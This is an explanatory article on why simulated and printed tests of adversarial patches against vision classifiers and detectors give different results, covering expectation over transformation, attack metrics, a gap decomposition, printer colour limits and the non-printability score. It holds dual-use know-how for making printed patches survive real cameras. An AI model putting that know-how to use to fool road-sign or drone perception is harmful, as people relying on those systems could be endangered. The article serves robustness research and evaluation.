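# Simulated and printed tests of adversarial attacks on vision models: why their results differ and how the difference is checked

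## What a simulated test and a printed test each measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For a vision model, the input is an image, and the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known example in which a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after faint, computed noise is added.

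Adversarial noise that covers the whole image suits an attacker who can edit the file. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one region, and it can be as garish as the attacker likes. An attacker can print it and fix it to a stop sign, a wall or the roof of a car, which changes the scene rather than the file. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) distinguishes its decals, designed for vehicle roofs seen from drones, from earlier attacks on aerial images because a decal must still work after it has been printed, lit and captured by a camera.

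The victim model is the model on which researchers test an attack. It may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image; a detector, which draws boxes around objects, with a confidence for each; or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and parameters and can calculate how changing any pixel affects its output. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a different model and relies on it also causing errors in the victim. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) rate white-box attacks as the most efficient kind, but for a particular pair of models, an attack can work better on the one it was not developed on. Shrestha and colleagues made one decal with access to two models, including the segmentation model SegFormer-B0. Compared with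 an ordinary decal of the same size, it raised the failure rate in simulation by 0.10 for SegFormer-B0 and by 0.49 for DeepLabv3-R101, a model they had not used to make it.

### Two ways to run the test

A simulated test happens entirely in software. In the simplest version, the tester pastes the patch into image files and runs the model under attack on them. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a test that inserts patches directly into aerial images of a street, both with and without artificial weather. In a more elaborate version, the tester attaches the patch to a surface in a three-dimensional scene and renders pictures from chosen camera positions. Both versions replace physical changes with numerical proxies, which are calculations on the image, such as a brightness shift in place of a passing cloud.

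In a printed test, the tester prints the pattern, places it in a scene and photographs it, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio first did in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). A scanner can replace the camera, as it does for the ballot bubbles in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026). Some physical tests use a screen instead of print. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) shows its patches on a digital screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting, with life-sized cardboard cut-outs as the people to hide. This setup includes the effects of a real lens and sensor, but it doesn't measure how much printing weakens an attack.

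The advantages of simulation are mainly scale and control. *PADetBench* (2024) covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations, and it uses simulation because strictly aligned pictures of different attacks are hard to capture in the real world. Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *AdvScene* that a photograph fixes a single pose, distance, light and background, and that repeating it along many camera paths is slow and sometimes unsafe. A photograph does, however, capture everything that happened to the patch, including effects nobody thought to model.

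### From the file to the model

A car-roof decal of the kind Shrestha and colleagues study begins as a digital grid of 256 by 256 colour values that will cover a square two metres on a side. Each cell in the grid can be any colour.

The first obstacle for a printed attack is the printer, which can reproduce only the colours in its gamut, the set that its inks can produce on a given paper or vinyl. Its colour management moves every other colour to the edge of that set. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions. That figure counts a barely visible shift the same as a change of hue, so it measures how many pixels changed but not by how much. A simulated test that simply pastes the patch into an image omits these colour changes. Shrestha and colleagues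 approximate printing in the software that makes their decals by restricting colours to a fixed ink set and randomly varying the material's reflectance, its gloss and the illumination.

In a printed test, the tester next attaches the patch to an object. A glossy material reflects highlights, and a curved one bends the pattern. Wang and colleagues note that digital pasting treats the target as flat even where it isn't. Simulations also usually approximate changes in lighting by brightening or darkening the whole patch, whereas a real shadow may fall across half of it.

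The camera then views the print from some distance and angle. Software imitates this by shrinking, rotating or warping the patch before pasting it. Yuan and Zhang object that a pasted patch is a flat overlay, so it can keep its front-facing appearance in a view where a patch on a real surface would be oblique, partly out of sight or too small. A rendered scene avoids much of this problem because the patch is attached to a surface that turns with the viewpoint.

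The lens blurs the light slightly, and the sensor averages the light that falls on each pixel and adds noise. At the 5.6 centimetres per pixel that Shrestha and colleagues assume, the decal's 256 columns span about 36 pixels. If the camera or the car moves during the exposure, the pattern also smears. Their renders vary the time of day but leave out motion blur, rain and haze, because the simulated camera stands still and the weather is always clear.

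A camera's processor converts the sensor's readings into an ordinary red-green-blue image, and different processors do this differently. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), the same altered sensor data produced a different colour perturbation on each processor. Two cameras side by side can therefore produce different images of the same printed patch. When a tester pastes a patch into an existing photograph, only the background has been through a camera's processor.

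Finally, software resizes or crops the image for the model. This step can be identical in simulated and printed tests, but a laboratory may add further processing. The ballot experiment in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* aligns each scan, cuts out the bubbles and passes them through a denoising network, so its printed test measures the classifier and the denoiser together.

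### Making a patch and grading one

Real viewing conditions vary all at once, and the standard way to handle that in software is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary attack looks for a pattern that fools the model in one particular image. EOT looks for one that works on average over a whole distribution $T$ of transformations. If $x$ is the original, $x'$ the altered version and $y^*$ the wrong label that the attacker wants, the aim is to maximise

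$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

The left-hand term is the model's average log-probability for the wrong label after a random transformation $t$. The other term penalizes visible change, where $d$ measures colour difference and $\lambda$ is its weight. At each step, the computer draws new transformations and adjusts the pattern to do better on them. For flat images, Athalye and colleagues used rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, small brightness shifts, noise and changes of position. Wang and colleagues list a similar set from later work and say what each transformation represents: scaling for distance, brightness for illumination, contrast for the camera's settings, and cropping for framing and occlusion.

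The method an attacker uses to make a patch can also be used to test it. The tester keeps the pattern fixed, draws new transformations from a distribution and counts how often the attack works. Athalye and colleagues did this for 1,000 flat images, with 1,000 random transformations each, and the model gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time on average.

The transformations used to grade the patterns came from the same distribution as those used to make them, so a high score means only that the optimisation worked for that distribution. Athalye and colleagues say that their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and that for physical objects they had to use a "proxy distribution" because nobody can model every physical effect. Making and grading patches can also be separate steps. The benchmark *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) randomly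 rotates and shifts finished patches and grades 127 models on the results, without adapting the patches to each model, and then runs a check with printed patches. Yuan and Zhang point out that EOT improves how people generate patches, but a patch no longer changes once it is on a wall, and the scene determines which views of it a camera gets. A claim that a patch is "robust under EOT" could mean that it was made using random transformations or that it was graded on them, and only the grading is a measurement.

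### The scores

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible test images on which the attack has its intended effect. Shrestha and colleagues count a vehicle as eligible only if the victim model had found it before the decal was added, and the area shared by the predicted and true regions was at least half of their combined area. One of their victim models takes a text description of what to look for. When they gave it "a vehicle seen from above", it found no vehicle well enough to qualify. They report the success rate in that case as undefined, because the attack can't be responsible for misses that happened without the decal.

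Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the model still labels correctly, so a lower value means a stronger attack. It can differ from 100% minus the ASR because the two can be calculated over different sets of images. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those 80 while the other 20 stay wrong. The ASR is 50% over the 80 eligible images, and robust accuracy is 40% over all 100.

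Detectors need a different measure, because one image may contain several objects, and the detector may miss some and report others that aren't there. Average precision (AP) combines both kinds of error. As the tester lowers the confidence a box needs to count, the detector finds more of the real objects but usually also draws more false boxes. AP averages the share of correct boxes over that whole range. An attack tries to lower AP, but false boxes lower it too, so a patch that the detector mistakes for an object can reduce AP without hiding any real objects.

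Criticality is how serious a threat an attack is under realistic conditions. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, measure it as the difference between a patch's effect in the position for which the attacker optimised it and its effect after a change such as a new position, a new size or a retrained network. Interpreting this difference also requires the patch's original effect, because the drop can be small simply because the patch barely worked in the first place.

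### Splitting the gap

Suppose a patch has a success rate of 0.78 in a simulated test and 0.40 in a printed test. Some of the difference can come just from which views each test included, though the simulation may also overstate the patch's strength.

Call a set of viewing circumstances a condition, $c$. Yuan and Zhang describe one by the camera's orientation, its position relative to the object and its lens settings, and they score each image 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. Let $s_{\text{sim}}(c)$ be the success rate in simulated images under condition $c$, and $s_{\text{phys}}(c)$ the rate in photographs of the print under the same condition. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}$ be an average over the conditions in the simulated test and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{phys}}$ an average over those in the printed test. Then

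$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[s_{\text{sim}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{phys}}[s_{\text{phys}}]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[s_{\text{sim}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{phys}}[s_{\text{sim}}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{phys}}[s_{\text{sim}}-s_{\text{phys}}].$$

The equation adds and subtracts $\mathbb{E}_{\text{phys}}[s_{\text{sim}}]$, the score the simulation would give on the printed test's conditions. This separates two causes of the difference. The bracket on the right is the conditions part, which compares the same simulation's average scores over two different mixes of views. The remaining term is the image part, which compares scores for the same view when software forms the image and when ink, light and a camera form it.

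Here is an invented example.

| | Near views | Far views |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the simulated test | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the printed test | 50% | 50% |
| Success in simulation | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Success in print | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The simulated total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The printed total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the gap is 0.38. The simulation would have scored 0.60 on the printed test's even mix of views. The conditions part of the gap is therefore 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18, and the image part is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Nearly half of the apparent exaggeration arises because most of the simulated views were close up.

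The totals can also be misleading in the other direction, because matching totals do not establish that a simulation forms its images correctly. If 80% of the simulated views in the table were far ones, the simulated total would be 0.42, almost equal to the printed 0.40. The image part of the difference would still be 0.20, but a conditions part of −0.18 would cancel most of it.

The split also depends on which test's conditions are used to compare the images. Under the simulated test's original mix of conditions, the same 0.38 divides into 0.12 for conditions and 0.26 for images. Both splits are valid, but using the printed test's conditions is usually more practical because rendering an extra view takes far less work than printing and photographing one. This requires a record of where the camera was and a simulator that can reproduce the conditions in the photographs. If half the photographs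 show rain and the simulator can't render rain, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{phys}}[s_{\text{sim}}]$ can't be computed.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples", by Athalye and colleagues, reports both kinds of test. In rendered images of 200 textured objects, the model gave the attacker's label 83.4% of the time on average. In photographs of two 3D-printed objects, it did so in 82 of 100 pictures of a turtle and 59 of 100 pictures of a baseball. The photographers chose viewpoints by walking around the objects and moving them up and down. Athalye and colleagues decline to call these viewpoints random because they weren't drawn from a defined distribution. They had also optimised the two printed patterns over a wider set of transformations than the 200 rendered ones. The photographs are good evidence that the attack can survive fabrication, but they don't show whether it worked less often on the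 baseball because of the viewpoints or the printed colours.

The two tests may also define success differently, a third source of disagreement that the identity does not account for. Of the 100 baseball photographs, 59 got the label the attacker wanted ("espresso"), 31 got another wrong label and 10 got the right one. The success rate is 59% if only the attacker's chosen label counts and 90% if any wrong label does. If a simulated test used the looser rule and a printed test the stricter one, the identity would include those 31 percentage points in the image part, even though the images had not changed.

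## How an evaluation made only of numerical transformations grades an attack

Labarbarie and colleagues ranked patch attacks by the danger they would pose to a real system, with self-driving cars as their running example. Their framework is a list of changes that a computer can make to the image, the patch or the detector, so they did not have to print anything. They count an attack as critical if it stays effective under these changes.

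The list has eight settings in three categories. Radiometric settings change pixel values, usually over the whole image, to imitate weather, brightness or JPEG compression. Geometric settings rescale, crop or rotate the patch, or move it away from the position for which the attacker optimised it. Transferability settings keep the image unchanged and change the detector, using either different parameters in the same architecture or another architecture. The list includes these settings, although they are unrelated to printing, because an attacker seldom has the exact network inside the car. Software can test them well because the substitute detector is a real network rather than a proxy.

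The tester picks an attack, a detector and a set of labelled photographs, and optimises a patch at one position. The next step is to measure AP on the clean photographs, and again with the patch at that same position, where it should be at its strongest. Then the tester makes one change from the list and measures AP again. The patch's effect under setting $s$ is the drop it causes,

$$E_s=A_{\text{clean},s}-A_{\text{patch},s},$$

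where $A_{\text{clean},s}$ and $A_{\text{patch},s}$ are the AP without and with the patch. Criticality compares $E_s$ with $E_{\text{train}}$, the effect at the training position, and the ratio $E_s/E_{\text{train}}$ gives the share of the effect that survives.

### Three patches and two changes

Labarbarie and colleagues tested the framework on three attacks. In each, the patch is placed away from the objects but is meant to disrupt the detector's output for them. Dpatch (Liu and colleagues, 2018) makes the detector respond to the patch as if it were the only object in the image. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, instead maximised the detector's error on the real objects. The attack by Saha and colleagues (2020) lowers the probability of one chosen class, which was "person" in this experiment.

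The detector was YOLOv2, which was about five years old in 2022, so the results don't show how a current detector would perform. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with labelled boxes. Labarbarie and colleagues resized each one to 416 by 416 pixels and put a 100 by 100 pixel patch in the top-left corner, where it covered about 6% of the image. They kept only photographs in which no object of interest touched the patch. Any box the detector drew on the patch was therefore false, and the patch hadn't covered any person the detector missed.

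The paper reports two of the eight settings, one with different YOLO parameters and one with the patch moved to the bottom-right corner. Moving the patch required a different selection of photographs, because people had to be clear of the new corner, and this changed the clean AP from 76.13% to 80.01%. In each cell below, the left AP includes false detections on the patch and the right AP excludes them.

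| AP for "person", % | Dpatch | Lee–Kolter patch | Saha patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training position (clean: 76.13) | 71.42 / 75.01 | 10.56 / 74.36 | 59.36 / 59.47 |
| Different network parameters (clean: 76.13) | 73.34 / 75.25 | 60.35 / 75.42 | 75.55 / 75.55 |
| Opposite corner (clean: 80.01) | 70.61 / 77.87 | 53.02 / 78.73 | 74.28 / 75.87 |

At the training position, the Saha patch lowered AP by 16.77 points, from 76.13% to 59.36%. In the opposite corner, it lowered AP by 5.73 points, from 80.01% to 74.28%, about a third as much.

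Subtracting each attacked score from its own clean score matters because the clean score changes too. The attacked score rose by 14.92 points between the two corners, but 3.88 of those points came from the photographs, on which YOLOv2's score rose even without a patch. Labarbarie and colleagues describe the change using only attacked scores, 59.47% and then 75.87% with the false boxes left out. About a quarter of the attack's effect was left when 75.87% is compared with the correct clean score, 80.01%. Comparing it with the original clean score, 76.13%, would make it seem that almost nothing was left.

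Changing the network weakened the Saha patch more, reducing its effect from 16.77 points to 0.58. The second figure is slightly uncertain because Labarbarie and colleagues give only one clean score for the top-left photographs, with no separate score for the second network. If that network scored slightly higher or lower than the original on clean images, the patch's true effect could be larger or smaller than 0.58 points.

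Dpatch's effect was 4.71 points at the training position and 9.40 points in the opposite corner. Its surviving share of 200% makes it the most robust of the three patches by that measure, even though it was the weakest at the training position. With only one figure per cell and no repeated runs, it is impossible to tell whether the effect doubled because of the patch itself or because of which photographs happened to be in each set.

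### False boxes on the patch

The Lee–Kolter patch has two results in its table cell, which differ in whether boxes on the patch itself are counted. The patch lowered AP at the training position by 65.57 points when every detection was counted, by far the largest effect in the table, but by only 1.77 points when the boxes on the patch were left out.

False boxes alone can greatly lower AP. Suppose a set of photographs contains 100 people and a detector finds them all, but a patch also makes it produce 100 false "person" boxes, each with higher confidence than any correct box. As the tester lowers the confidence threshold, all the false boxes are counted before any of the correct ones. The share of correct boxes is never more than half at any threshold, so AP can't exceed 50%.

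Counting false boxes changes the ranking of the patches as well as the size of their effects. At the training position, the Lee–Kolter patch was the strongest when false boxes were counted, and the Saha patch was the strongest when they were not. With false boxes counted, the Lee–Kolter patch still lowered the detector's score by 26.99 points after the move to the opposite corner, more than the Saha patch did even at its best position. Labarbarie and colleagues leave false boxes out because they study what they call the contextual effect, which is whether a patch on a wall can make a car miss a pedestrian elsewhere in the scene. That focus is reasonable, but braking for people who aren't there is also a failure, and the verdict "low" would be hard to defend for it from this table.

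A later experiment with the same attack found a similar split on a different detector, Faster R-CNN. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, attacked several versions of it with digital patches. For the version they trained on drone photographs of a military vehicle, a large patch cut mean AP from 0.71 to 0.02, but mean recall, which measures how many of the real objects the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found most of the vehicles, but false boxes swamped them. For a version trained on aerial photographs of cars, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, while an unoptimised patch of the same size reduced it to 0.38. So the attack can also remove real objects from the output, and whether it does seems to depend on the detector and its training.

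The 1.77 points also call for caution because Labarbarie and colleagues kept every box with a confidence above 0.0005, which is nearly all of them, and AP depends more on the order of the boxes than on their confidence values. If a patch cut the confidence of every real person from 0.9 to 0.1, the order would stay the same, and so would the AP with false boxes left out, but a car that ignored boxes below 0.5 would detect none of them. Lee and Kolter give 0.5 as the default for real-time detection and also report scores at that threshold, where their patch lowered mean AP on YOLOv3 from 40.9% to 7.2%. Neither that figure, which includes false boxes, nor the AP at a threshold of 0.0005 shows how many real objects disappeared.

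### From the table to "low"

Labarbarie and colleagues conclude that the threat from state-of-the-art patch attacks "is low when deployed in a realistic context", but their evidence for this claim about physical deployment comes from two changes made in software.

They say they give no radiometric results because the observations were "discordant", but they don't elaborate. This could mean that the patches survived some changes of brightness or weather and failed under others, or that the three attacks behaved differently. Either result would be useful to know, since light and weather are among the first conditions that affect a printed patch. The conclusion also extends the finding about networks to architectures that aren't in the table. The framework has no settings for the printer, the paper or the camera, unless JPEG compression counts as part of the camera.

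The two changes they do report are also limited as evidence about these attacks, because every patch was optimised in one corner. For the version of their patch meant for physical use, Lee and Kolter's published method instead draws a random position anywhere in the image at each step, along with a random size between 80 and 120 pixels, small rotations and a brightness factor between 0.4 and 1.6. Placed at random positions in test photographs, that patch lowered YOLOv3's mean AP from 55.4% to 13.8% at a low confidence threshold. The detector and the photographs differ from those in the table, so the two results can't be compared directly. But a patch optimised only in the top-left corner might well fail in the bottom-right one, and its failure there is weak evidence about patches made to work anywhere.

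Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam in natural light. YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects elsewhere in the frame, including moving ones. The patch had less influence on distant objects and failed to suppress detections when the model was confident enough. They give no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the effect can survive printing but not how often.

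The table shows that only the Saha patch had much power to hide people elsewhere in the image to begin with, and that it lost most of that power when either the corner or the network parameters changed. With false boxes left out, the other two patches never lowered the detector's score by more than 2.14 points in any setting, so there was little effect for a change to remove. Even without a printed test, these results count against using any of the three patches to hide people. In footage from a moving car, the patch shifts across the frame, and if it fails after a digital shift, it is unlikely to do better once printing and a camera lens have also degraded it. Labarbarie and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't show that every possible patch attack has a low impact, and they present the framework as a way to test future attacks.

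Hartnett and colleagues fixed four-foot-square prints of Lee–Kolter patches to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone in the Mojave Desert, mostly from 400 feet up. They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. When they pasted a patch digitally into the same footage, it worked, so the desert scenes did not cause the failure. Close-up phone photographs of the prints also produced many false detections, which suggests that printing alone hadn't destroyed the pattern.

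Hartnett and colleagues' best guess is that the patches failed because of scale. In one purely digital check, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect, and so did shrinking the background around it. Rescaling is one of the eight settings in the framework of Labarbarie and colleagues, and it costs almost nothing to run. Running it on these patches would have given a strong warning before anyone hired a drone. But Labarbarie and colleagues didn't report the rescaling result, so their "low" grade agrees with the failure in the desert but didn't predict it. The desert result has a similar limitation to theirs, because Hartnett and colleagues made seven of their eight patches without any random transformations. The eighth, which they optimised over random sizes, did no better.

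### The two success rates in DARTS

Four years earlier, in *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) had used numerical proxies only to decide which altered road signs were worth printing. They started from pictures of traffic signs, company logos and blank discs, and altered each so that a classifier would label it as a traffic sign the attacker had chosen.

They scored the results in two ways. The virtual attack success (VAS) is the share of altered images that the classifier gives the attacker's label when nobody changes them any further. For the simulated physical attack success (SPAS), they applied 10 random combinations of brightness, perspective and resizing to each image and counted again. With $N$ altered images $x'_i$, each with a target label $y^*_i$, and random transformations $t_{ij}$,

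$$\text{SPAS}=\frac{1}{10N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\big[f(t_{ij}(x'_i))=y^*_i\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier and the bracket counts 1 if the label is the target and 0 otherwise. They also define a deterioration rate, $1-\text{SPAS}/\text{VAS}$, which is the share of the virtual success that the transformations remove. It is close kin to the criticality of Labarbarie and colleagues, with the attack's own undisturbed performance as the reference.

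SPAS can separate attacks that have nearly the same VAS. On 1,000 traffic signs, an established attack with no random transformations in its optimisation had a VAS of 97.91% and a SPAS of 46.74%. The attack in DARTS, which does use them, had a VAS of 99.07% and a SPAS of 95.50%. More than half of the established attack's successes disappeared under small changes of angle, size and light, even though Sitawarin and colleagues had adjusted its settings to help it.

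The comparison favours their own method. They optimised their signs over the same three kinds of transformation that SPAS uses and tuned the method's settings for a high SPAS, so the score of 95.50% comes from a test the method was optimised for. Scores were lower on higher-resolution pictures, which could be printed at the size of a road sign. Altered traffic signs had a VAS of 54.34% and a SPAS of 36.65%, while logos had a VAS of 85.71% and a SPAS of 65.07%.

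Sitawarin and colleagues justify SPAS by arguing that printing every sign and testing it by hand would be "prohibitively expensive", whereas each sign takes about a minute to compute and the transformations take almost no time. So they used the simulated results to choose signs that worked well, printed those, and filmed them with a camera on a passing car.

Printed signs succeeded more than 90% of the time, both for altered traffic signs and for signs made from other images. This is well above the simulated scores, the opposite of what one would expect if printing weakens an attack. The most likely explanation is that SPAS averages over every sign the method produced, while the drive-by tests used signs picked for doing well. Suppose 35 out of 100 signs work under every transformation and the other 65 under none. SPAS is then 35%, but if someone prints three of the 35 working signs and the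 simulation perfectly predicts how they perform, the printed success rate is 100%.

The systems under test also differed. In the simulated test, the transformed picture went straight to the classifier, while in the road test a separate detector first had to find the circular sign in the video and crop it. Because the signs, views and software all differed, the gap between 36.65% and 90% doesn't show that the simulation was wrong.

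An attacker needs only one good sign, so it makes sense to select signs by their simulated scores. The drive-by results show that signs with good scores can work in print, but not whether the scores separate signs that work from signs that fail. Testing that would also require printing signs that scored badly. If those worked on the road too, SPAS would have been rejecting good attacks.

### Cost and repeatability

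Cost alone would justify using proxies for a first sift, but they also have a scientific advantage, because anyone can run the same test again. Hartnett and colleagues recorded 22 video sequences on one bright day, with glare on the Jeep, dust behind it and trees in the way. Another team with another patch could never film under quite the same conditions. A digital benchmark avoids this problem. *ImageNet-Patch* applies the same 10 finished patches to the same 5,000 photographs, so every model is tested on an identical set of 50,000 images. Researchers can add a new model to the comparison without optimising a new patch.

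Fixed images also make controls easy. When the testers replaced the optimised patches with random ones, the correlation between models' accuracy on clean images and their accuracy on patched images was 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the optimised patches. So the optimised patterns affected some models more than those models' accuracy on clean images would suggest, an effect that covering part of the image with a random patch didn't have.

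*ImageNet-Patch* tests a narrow set of changes. It rotates and moves its patches but keeps them 50 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. The paper gives a car approaching a stop sign as an example of why patches must survive such transformations, but its test leaves out how a patch would grow in the image as the car got closer. The paper calls the evaluation approximate for another reason: the patches were optimised for three other models, and an attack optimised for the model under test would probably be stronger. For comparison, it cites APRICOT, a set of 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. APRICOT includes real distances and lighting, but adding a new patch to it requires taking new photographs.

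Software also lets a tester change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which would be very slow with printed signs. Sitawarin and colleagues did this 13 times, with hundreds of signs each time. When they left random perspective and brightness out of the optimisation, SPAS was 6.26%, against 36.65% with their usual settings. When they left out only brightness, it was 34.56%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from preparing the signs for changes of angle.

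The simulated brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, which only crudely imitates sunlight. It made little difference, perhaps because lighting hardly affects the attack on these signs, or perhaps because the simulated change is too mild to weaken it. More simulated images of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but photographs of the printed signs in different light could, if each were paired with a simulated image from the same camera position.

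## What printing does to colour and fine detail

Printing can remove most of a patch's effect, even with a good printer and a close camera. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* measured this with two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. Without a patch, the detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97. Patches inserted digitally lowered it to 0.66, but the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90. The stickers had less than a quarter of the digital patches' effect, although they came from an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and the camera was half a metre away.

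Printing weakened the attack more for some objects than for others. On YOLOv3, the printed patches lowered average confidence across the five objects from 0.96 to 0.88, almost entirely because confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.58. They did almost nothing to hide the other four objects. Confidence in the potted plant rose from 0.81 to 0.87, although the digital patch had cut it to 0.25.

The paper attributes the difference in results to inaccurate printed colours and camera noise. Part of its evidence is that 99.34% of pixels differed after printing, but 78.26% also differed between consecutive photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the changes distinguishes printing from camera noise better. On average, the most altered pixel moved by 221 levels out of 255 between file and print, and by 75 between repeated photographs. Printing clearly changes the image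 in ways that camera noise does not, but the experiment doesn't isolate colour from the other differences between a pasted patch and a photographed one.

### How a colour gets from the file to the camera

A file stores each colour as three numbers, which set how much red, green and blue light a screen emits. A printer instead lays down inks, usually cyan, magenta, yellow and black, which absorb part of the light that falls on the paper. The paper reflects the rest. Colour-management software chooses the inks and replaces any colour outside the printer's gamut, using a profile that describes the colours one printer produces on one material.

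Colour management is designed for human viewers. The International Color Consortium's *Effects of Gray Balance and Tone Reproduction on CCA* distinguishes a shared appearance among several prints from an exact match between two colours. It discusses a printing standard with seven reference printing conditions, and a picture prepared for one of them can keep its general appearance under another. But a detector works from pixel values, which can change throughout the picture even when the print looks right to people.

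Printing also alters fine detail, because most printers make intermediate colours out of tiny dots and ink spreads a little into the paper, which softens edges. These effects matter more for small patterns. Each cell of the two-metre car-roof decal in the study by Shrestha and colleagues would be almost 8 millimetres wide, far wider than a printed dot, so the camera's resolution would limit the detail much more than printing would. On a small sticker, the details of the pattern can be much closer in size to the dots.

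The last step is the capture. Before any processing, the value that a camera sensor records in colour channel $k$ is

$$v_k=\int E(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda,$$

where $E(\lambda)$ is the amount of light at wavelength $\lambda$, $R(\lambda)$ is the share of it that the surface reflects, and $S_k(\lambda)$ is the sensor's sensitivity. Light multiplies the surface's reflectance, whereas the brightness change that Sitawarin and colleagues used for their road signs adds a constant to every pixel. The integral also means that two surfaces can look identical under one lamp and different under another, because quite different curves $R(\lambda)$ can give the same three values. The red, green and blue numbers in a file therefore don't contain enough information to predict how its print will look when the light changes.

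### The non-printability score

The usual way to allow for a printer in software comes from Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, who attacked face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. They wanted the computer to avoid colours that their printer couldn't make, so they gave every pixel a non-printability score. If $P$ is a list of printable colours and $\hat p$ is the colour of a pixel, the score is

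$$\text{NPS}(\hat p)=\prod_{p\in P}\lVert\hat p-p\rVert,$$

the product of the pixel's distances from every colour on the list. A pixel that exactly matches any printable colour scores zero, because one of the factors is zero. The scores of all the pixels add up to the score of the pattern, and the optimisation tries to keep that total low while it makes the attack work. The score is a penalty and not a prohibition, so a finished pattern can still contain colours that the printer can't reproduce.

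Multiplying the distances can also give a lower score to a colour that is farther from any printable one. Suppose the printable colours are three greys, at 0, 0.8 and 1 on a scale from black to white. A requested grey of 0.05 is 0.05 from the nearest printable grey and scores 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.036. A requested grey of 0.9 is twice as far from its nearest printable greys but scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, because it is close to two of them. A low score can therefore mean that a colour is near several printable colours, even if it matches none of them.

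The larger problem is that the list of printable colours describes only one printer. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues made the list by printing a palette that covered a fifth of the red-green-blue colour space, photographing it, and treating the colours in the photograph as printable. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) reports that they printed their eyeglass frames on glossy paper with an Epson XP-830 inkjet printer. Because the listed colours came from a photograph, they also depend on the camera and the light in the room. Another printer would fail to reproduce some colours on the list and would reproduce others that are missing from it.

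Shrestha and colleagues say that researchers typically compute the score against a generic set of colours instead of measuring the printer they use. They also describe the original score, by Sharif and colleagues, as using a fixed reference palette. That criticism seems unfair if Wiyatno and colleagues describe the original procedure correctly, but it does apply to anyone who reuses a list of colours without printing a new palette.

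### Measuring one printer

To test how accurately their printer reproduced colours, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, evenly spaced through the red-green-blue cube, on the material they planned to use. They scanned the chart, straightened the scan using markers at its corners, and compared each printed colour with the one they had requested.

They measured the differences with CIEDE2000, a formula that scores how different two colours look to a person. It starts from CIELAB, a colour space with coordinates for lightness ($L^*$), green to red ($a^*$) and blue to yellow ($b^*$). The formula then adjusts the distance between two colours because people notice some changes more easily than others. The smallest difference a person can see with the colours side by side is about 1. The median difference on the chart was 14.4, which is obvious at a glance, and one colour in twenty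 differed by more than 24.9.

The printed colours were also duller. Chroma, $C^*=\sqrt{(a^*)^2+(b^*)^2}$, is a colour's distance from grey, and its average over the chart fell from 60.1 to 32.7, a loss of 46%.

These figures only partly describe a printed attack. The 14.4 includes any colour error from the scanner, which has its own lamp and sensor. CIEDE2000 measures colour difference as people see it, but a neural network may react strongly to a shift that people barely notice, or ignore one that they find glaring. The chart consists of flat squares, so it doesn't show how well the printer reproduces edges and small shapes. The chart is still much better than a borrowed list because it comes from the actual printer and material.

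### Two decals that differ only in their colours

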